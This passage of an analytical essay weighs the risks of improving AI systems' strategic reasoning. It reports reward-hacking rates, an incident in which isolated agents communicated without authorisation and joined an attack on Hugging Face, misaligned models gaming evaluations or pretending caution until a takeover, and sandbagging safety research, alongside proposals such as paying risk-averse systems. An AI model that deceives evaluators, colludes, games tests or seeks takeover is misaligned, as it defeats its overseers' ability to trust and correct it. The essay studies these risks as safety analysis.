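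The story also suggests that it matters a lot which system gets the skill. Better judgement might have led Agent-2 to warn people before anyone built Agent-4, but in Agent-4 it would have been one more advantage over them. It may be hard to give the skill to one system and keep it from the other, because developers build new systems from existing ones, and skills can carry over even if alignment doesn't. So p should be the probability that the system and its successors are all aligned. If the first has a 90% chance of being aligned, and each of the next two has an 85% chance of being aligned if the one before it is, the chance that all three are aligned is 65%, just below the threshold of two thirds.

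### What is known about alignment today

Nobody has measured p. Developers instead publish assessments of how likely misalignment in their current models is to lead to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for Anthropic's models of summer 2025 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

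A low risk of catastrophe doesn't imply a high p. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and partly that safeguards would probably limit the harm a misaligned model could do. A misaligned model could pose little risk because it was too weak or too closely watched. Anthropic also claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, which is closer to a claim about p. But it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

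Dai's plan would weaken the argument about covert capabilities. Planning when to hide something and when to act is a strategic skill, so a rating of "low" for today's models may not apply to the same models after someone improves their strategic reasoning.

Outside reviewers have broadly agreed with the rating, though with limited access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

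Tests of behaviour show large differences between models. The security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task it was given. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
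| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A model that cheats on a test is misaligned to that extent, but a model may cheat without tending to seek power, or tend to seek power without ever cheating. Still, using a single p for every company's systems would be a mistake.

The most serious recent evidence comes from an investigation, not from laboratory tests of honesty. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with each other without authorisation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

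One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors disclaim any special knowledge of AI, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Whether they did makes little difference to the calculation, since H depends on what systems do. How far such agents would go matters more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of these incidents to find out whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse, and whether its training had rewarded the behaviour. The answers would be better evidence about p than the number of agents that took part.

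Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a system is 70% likely to be aligned. If aligned systems pass the evaluator's test 99% of the time and misaligned ones pass it 20% of the time, a pass raises that estimate to 92%. But if misaligned systems learn enough strategy to work out what the evaluator hopes to see, and so pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to 74%. Improving systems' strategic reasoning could therefore make it harder to tell whether the improvement was safe. Anthropic warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", in a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

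With evidence like this, one careful person could put p at 50% for the next generation of systems and another at 90%. They would then disagree about whether Dai's project should go ahead, even if they agreed about everything else.

### Aligned with an aggressor

Even if p were 100%, a perfectly aligned system would still serve whoever directed it, which could be a government planning to seize a province or a faction planning a coup. Even the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, in which people keep control, leaves a small committee in charge of an extremely capable system. *AI 202X* points out that this ending still carries a risk of power grabs. The committee has to decide whether the system should serve all of humanity or only Americans, and whether anything should stop the committee itself from becoming too powerful.

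The earlier sum can include this. Let m be the share of aligned systems that serve aggressors, and let A be the amount by which better strategy raises the risk in their hands. The work now pays if

p[(1 − m)B − mA] > (1 − p)H.

If A is 0.05 and a fifth of aligned systems serve aggressors, the bracket falls from 0.05 to 0.03, so p has to exceed 77% instead of 67%. If half do, the bracket is zero and no value of p is high enough.

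*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020), which first set out a research programme for the field, describes the difficulty of avoiding this by teaching systems to cooperate and not to fight. It points out that the abilities behind cooperation also serve coercion, which it defines as using threats or force to get something from someone. Understanding what people want helps an agent find a deal they will like, and also find their weaknesses. An agent that has learned to make others believe its honest messages has learned much of what it needs to make them believe a lie. A means of making promises credible can also make threats credible.

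Cooperation can harm people outside the group. Criminals cooperate better when they have reputation systems and a currency the police can't trace, and bidders at an auction can agree to keep the price down. Dafoe and colleagues also cite research suggesting that firms that leave pricing to AI may end up colluding even if nobody communicates.

Suppose two shops buy a product for $30 and competition keeps their price at $32. They sell 100 units between them and make $200 in profit. Their pricing agents then learn that neither gains from undercutting the other, and the price settles at $45. Forty customers stop buying. The shops now make $900 on the other sixty, a gain of $700, but those sixty customers pay $780 more than before, and the forty who left lose out too. The agents have solved a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the shops and customers together are worse off.

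Training the good skills separately may not work either. Cooperation often depends on punishment, as when the parties to a contract accept that a court will penalise whoever breaks it. Competition between groups is also one of the main reasons people and animals learned to cooperate within them. If AI systems learn best in the same way, developers may struggle to teach them to cooperate without also teaching them to compete.

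The first of two good replies is that a skilled adviser will often advise an aggressor not to attack. Better advice can stop a leader who underestimates the chance of punishment and would otherwise attack. But if a leader is holding back only because of overestimating that chance, better advice may start a war. Fearon's examples of leaders who believed their own propaganda suggest that overconfidence is common.

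The other reply is Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually leave people better off on the whole. The people who cooperate benefit by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect, and if nearly everyone becomes better at cooperating, few people remain outside. This seems right, but it supports spreading the skill widely and gives little reason to welcome the period when a few companies and governments have much better strategists than everyone else.

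### Rivals who improve together

If both sides of a rivalry get better strategists, each may spend resources on them without gaining an advantage over the other. In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's gains from a stronger model almost cancelled out when both had one.

A simple model of a contest shows how much rivals can lose by competing on strategy. Two rivals compete for something worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of what the two spend on strategy. A rival that spends x against an opponent who spends y expects a net gain of 100x/(x + y) − x. It does best by spending until one more unit adds one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when 100y/(x + y)² = 1. If both do this, x and y both equal 25. Each rival then wins half the time and is left with 25 on average, compared with 50 if they had tossed a coin for the prize.

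Both would do better if they agreed on a limit. If each spent 5, each would expect 45. But one that secretly spent 17 would expect about 60, so they would need a way to check each other's spending.

Better strategy can also make winning more valuable. If the winner can use its skill to get twice as much from winning, the prize rises from 100 to 200 and each side spends 50. The skill may also make each side quicker to see the advantage of making a binding commitment first, which leaves both with less time to think.

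Dafoe and colleagues answer that gains in coercion tend to cancel while gains in cooperation add up. If two chess players both train hard, the balance between them hardly changes, but if two negotiators both get better at spotting trades, both can profit. Suppose each side pays 5 for a new adviser. The advisers let each side extract 10 from the other by threats, which cancels out, and help them find joint projects worth 8 to each. Both sides finish 3 ahead. If the projects were worth only 4 to each, both would finish 1 behind, and neither could safely have refused the adviser.

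So the answer depends on how much the new skill adds to cooperation, and the evidence from negotiation is mixed. The stronger models in Liang and Xu's experiment created more value mostly by avoiding blunders. Skilled bargainers who hide the worst terms they would accept can also miss deals that honest beginners would make.

Dafoe and colleagues say their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, observing that nuclear weapons haven't made the world more destructive because leaders who have them treat each other with much more restraint. That is true so far, but it is only one case, and in 1983 the outcome depended partly on one Soviet officer's doubts about a warning system. A balance of threats can make both sides safer in most years and still do more harm in the year it fails than it ever prevented.

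They also argue from history that more skill at cooperating should favour larger and more inclusive groups in the long run. Single cells combined into animals, and tribes into cities and then states, and the larger groups usually did better than smaller ones that lived by preying on others. But states also fought larger wars than tribes could, and many of the people they conquered never shared in the benefits.

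## Which parts could be improved without the rest

Although the same abilities serve cooperation and coercion, developers might improve the protective uses of strategic reasoning more than the dangerous ones. That depends partly on how they train a system, because it gets better at whatever they can score.

### Practice in games

In self-play, a system plays many games against copies of itself, a program works out who won, and training makes the winning moves more likely. The poker solver described earlier learned this way.

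In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) improved a language model's play without retraining it. They combined level-k thinking with ordinary code that did the arithmetic. They described a game to Llama-2-70B, an old model, and asked it many times what it would do. They used the frequencies of its answers as a mixed strategy, called level 0. Then they told the model that its opponent would probably play one of those answers, and collected its replies. A program tested each reply against samples of level-0 play over many rounds. The more rounds a reply won, the more often the level-1 strategy used it. Repeating these steps produced level 2 and higher levels.

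If each level replies only to the one below, the strategies can cycle. In rock, paper, scissors, if level 0 mostly plays rock, then level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. Kempinski and colleagues therefore also tried replying to an even mixture of all earlier levels, and to a Nash equilibrium among the strategies found so far. They report that in several auctions and resource-allocation games, their methods produced stronger strategies than simply asking the model did, and that an opponent who knew these strategies could exploit them less.

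The method needs a program that can calculate the payoffs for any combination of moves. Such a program is easy to write for an auction, which has clear rules, but nobody can write one for the decision whether to build a more powerful AI. The method also makes it hard to withhold strategic skill from users. If a developer left that skill out of a model's training, a user with such a program could add some of it back.

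### Scored forecasts

Where there are no rules, predictions can still be checked against events. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks a treaty has a 70% chance of passing. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30, so forecasters expect to score best when they report the probability they believe.

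Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes training forecasting systems on their track records. Developers could also avoid waiting for results by having a model predict past events that occurred after its training data ends. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters, but warns that past frequencies help least on some of the most important questions.

Strategic reasoning is also hard to score, because it requires a forecast for each action the reasoner might take, and only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked. If a government imposes sanctions on a rival instead of offering inspections, it never learns how the rival would have responded to the offer. A system could score very well on the forecasts that can be checked and still be wrong about the alternative the government should have chosen.

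### Expert judgement

For the largest decisions, trainers may have only people's opinions to judge a plan by. Forethought points out that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Until then, developers can run the same method on past events, check that its answers are consistent, or ask experts, but a coherent but wrong scenario can pass all of these tests.

Expert ratings are the weakest form of feedback because they reward whatever impresses the experts. Suppose half of the variation in ratings comes from the real quality of the plans and half from the experts' mistakes. Then a plan rated 20 points above average can be expected to be only about 10 points above average in quality. Adding experts helps if they make different mistakes. But if they have all learned the same wrong lesson from the Cold War, the system will learn it too, and no later result will correct it. Wei Dai thinks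 people are terrible at strategic thinking, which would be a reason both to want AI help and to doubt the people grading it.

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong accepts that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom because trainers can use problems with known solutions, or simulators. He thinks careful trainers could use both for wisdom too. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest.

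If that is right, ordinary training will tend to improve the wrong parts of strategic reasoning first. Prices, votes and battles all provide a score that a system can use to learn how to beat an opponent. Recognising that a contest isn't worth entering rarely provides a score, because nobody observes the disaster it prevented.

### Whether practice carries over

Dai's hope that high-level strategy will follow from lower-level strategy depends on transfer, meaning that practice at one task improves performance at another. The strongest result so far, from GENSTRAT, is that models' rankings in betting games were similar to their rankings in a market and a negotiation. But this compares different models and doesn't show whether training a model on one task improves it at the others. The rankings could be similar because some models have more of a general ability that helps with all these tasks,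 and practising one task might not improve that ability.

The other results don't show transfer either. Nagel's players improved by correcting their last guess, which helps only if the same game continues. Kempinski and colleagues' method starts again for every new game. A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model on betting games, then compare the advice both give on problems with no score, such as the earlier question about a rival's weapons programme with one fact changed.

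The same test should check whether the training changed the model's disposition. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes research in which training models to write insecure code also led them to deceive people and give malicious advice. Practice at zero-sum games, where helping the other player is always a mistake, might similarly teach a model to treat everyone as an opponent. The training could then make the model more aggressive without improving its judgement.

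### Tools that people use

One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* suggests building AI tools that improve the strategic competence of people and groups. The commenter expects this to reduce the danger that Dai sees in improving the AI systems themselves. In Dai's post, Dai calls improving human strategic thinking "more robustly good" but sees no obvious way to do it.

A tool that answers a question and then stops has fewer ways to do harm than an agent with a bank account and a goal. It can still mislead people, but they have time to consult another tool before acting.

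Forethought describes three such tools. A forecasting tool would turn a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones, estimate the probabilities and explain the result. An intelligence tool would search public records for the likely motives behind a politician's or company's announcement. A scenario planner would simulate a proposed policy hundreds of times, with language models playing the main actors and another model, the game master, deciding what their choices lead to. The planner would then report which events changed the outcome.

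Hundreds of simulations can all repeat the same error from the game master, so they are not hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. If the game master wrongly treats nuclear threats as usually effective, they will work in most of the runs, and the user may mistake this for a robust finding. Panda and Reddie's worry about what models learn from the public record on nuclear strategy applies here too.

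Other tools would help groups reach agreements. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, also from Forethought, proposes a mediator that interviews 3 to 300 people, suggests a common position and revises it when they complain. It also proposes a confidential AI auditor. Two organisations would agree on a list of questions, and the auditor would examine one organisation's data, give both organisations the answers and then delete the data.

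Such an auditor could help AI companies agree to slow down. Evaluators' access to trade secrets is already a problem, and with the auditor, one company could learn that another had kept to a limit on training without seeing how it trained its models. But the most useful versions would have to be extremely reliable, and Forethought considers this one of the harder tools to build.

The tools could also help people do harm. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* says that confidential coordination could make price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots easier. It also describes software that finds weaknesses in an institution's rules, which could help people drafting a constitution close loopholes and later help a president find the ones they missed. Forethought guesses that the benefits outweigh the harm if many people have the tools, but expects governments, companies and other organisations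 to be the main users at first. If better answers require more computing power, the richest users will get the best advice.

Leong is more optimistic about who would benefit. He thinks reckless people are less likely to value wisdom, would take longer to develop it, and might see their own foolishness if they got it. This may be true of advice about which goals to pursue, but it is much less convincing for advice about how a rival will respond to a threat, because a reckless leader would be glad to have that advice.

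Making people better strategists can also make honest bargaining harder. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that parties will sometimes gain by misleading a mediator. One of the coordination essay's authors accepts this in the comments, but hopes that real people won't be able to calculate when lying would help them. If the best lie depends on details too complicated to work out, people may as well tell the truth. A tool that worked out those details would remove this protection.

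Another commenter points out that if all negotiation systems run on the same model, they will have trouble with the same types of conflict and may favour the same positions.

A tool can also easily be turned into an agent. Anyone with access to a good strategic adviser could write a program that queries it for the next step and then carries out that step. Forethought's own plan for automated negotiation relies on AI delegates that bargain for their owners. Building tools instead of agents therefore keeps people in charge of decisions only as long as they choose to stay in charge.

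### Making conflict cheaper without making it more likely

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider people who leave a dispute to representatives, such as AI agents. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and a safe one does so however the representatives would have played.

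In the earlier game of chicken, two states dispute a territory and war is worth 0 to each. They could agree that if both mobilise, a simulated war will decide who gets the territory. If both then mobilised, each would expect 1.5 after paying for the mobilisation.

| | Column holds back | Column mobilises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row mobilises** | 5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

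Simply announcing the change would leave both sides worse off. Each side would now do better by mobilising whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other doesn't mobilise, 1.5 rather than 1 if it does). Both would therefore mobilise and get 1.5 each, less than the 1.67 they averaged in the original game's random equilibrium.

The states therefore also tell their agents to bargain as if a clash were still worth 0. The agents then have the same reasons to hold back, so they mobilise as often as before. In the random equilibrium, both mobilise in 4 cases out of 9, and each state then gets 1.5 instead of 0, which raises its average from 1.67 to 2.33. If the agents would have settled on one side backing down, the payoffs stay the same. Neither state has to predict which outcome the agents will reach, because each combination of moves is at least as good for both states as before.

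Oesterheld and Conitzer support the idea with proofs, which rest on assumptions about how representatives play. The most important is that an agent will play two games the same way if they differ only in the names of the moves and outcomes. A real agent might instead work out that the war was simulated and take more risks, as people do in wargames. A government could also be more willing to send its agent into a dispute once the worst outcome was less bad.

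Cheating is a bigger problem. If Column secretly tells its agent the true value of a clash, the agent will always mobilise. Column then averages 2.67 instead of 2.33 against an honest agent that mobilises two thirds of the time. Row averages 1.33, which is less than it got before the agreement. Each side therefore needs to be able to inspect the other agent's instructions and check that the agent actually follows them. The two sides must also agree on a substitute for war, which requires more bargaining.

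Where these conditions hold, the method has the unusual advantage of making failures of strategic reasoning less destructive without requiring the agents to reason any better or worse. It doesn't help the weaker party, however, because a state that could make its opponent back down before the agreement can still do so.

### Systems that dislike gambles

Risk aversion is intended for AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goals. Forethought proposes training systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. For example, a system could value wealth of w dollars at

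u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Suppose the system can choose between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. The $40 has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.33. The gamble has an expected utility of half of 1 − e^(−1), or 0.32, so the system takes the $40 even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

Under the same formula, even control of the whole universe is worth at most 1, so a 50% chance of a successful takeover is worth at most 0.5. Suppose people offer the system $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. The system values $394 at 0.98, so the offer is worth 0.51 × 0.98, or just over 0.5, and it cooperates. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough. A system that valued every dollar equally and had the same doubts about payment would demand 98% of the universe.

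Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum, partly in case the system is less risk-averse than its developers think. Too much risk aversion would also be dangerous. With 0.1 in the formula instead of 0.01, the system would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept the uncertain $394.

Such a system could still take risks for its employer. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take chances with the fund's money, and developers could pay the system in a similar way. Developers could also pay a misaligned system to reveal its goals, or to do safety research well when it would otherwise do it badly on purpose.

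Risk aversion is much easier to score than strategic judgement, because a formula gives the right answer to every gamble. Developers could offer a system thousands of real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They would reward the correct choice (here the gamble, because the sums are so small) and let the system spend its winnings under some supervision. They could train it on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000. Forethought reports that in early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

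A question about a huge gamble still differs from a real opportunity to take over, and nobody can safely train or test a system with a real opportunity. A system with ambitious goals might also recognise the training and pretend to be cautious until it could take over. Forethought argues that such pretence is less likely than with other kinds of alignment training, because a system can keep a strange goal, such as making paper clips, and still be risk-averse.

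The system also has to believe that people will pay it. Its developers control nearly everything it sees, and other people may make it false offers, so it has little reason to trust a promise without a record of real payments. Building that record is affordable if the wages are small.

The deal fails once a takeover looks more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive. If a system estimates a 95% chance of success and a 90% chance of being paid, no sum is large enough. Better strategic reasoning could show an overconfident system that its plan would probably fail, which makes the payment more attractive, or it could supply a plan that would work. Risk aversion is therefore most useful in systems that are capable enough to be dangerous but can't be confident that a takeover would succeed.

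Within that range, payment could lower the probability of alignment at which Dai's plan breaks even. If payment prevented half of the extra harm from misaligned systems, that probability would fall from two thirds to one half. Payment wouldn't protect against a loyal system working for a general planning a coup, because that system would be following instructions and its wages would give it a reason to continue.

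### Capability, disposition and control

| Proposal | What it mainly changes | What it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice in games, scored forecasts, expert ratings | Capability | What the system's users want |
| Tools for forecasting, planning and agreement | Who holds the skill | The risk that users have bad aims |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Disposition of the agents in one dispute | Which side gets its way |
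| Risk aversion | Disposition of the system | How well it can plan |

The entry for tools is the least clear-cut, because building a capable forecaster for people to use also increases AI capability. None of these proposals separates general strategic skill into safe and dangerous parts. Training a very narrow skill comes closest. For example, a system trained only to check training records against an agreed limit would help rivals keep their agreement and would be of little use to anyone planning an attack.

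Changes in disposition and control are also easier to reverse than changes in capability. If a company releases a risk-averse model for download, a user can train it to be less cautious without removing its skill.
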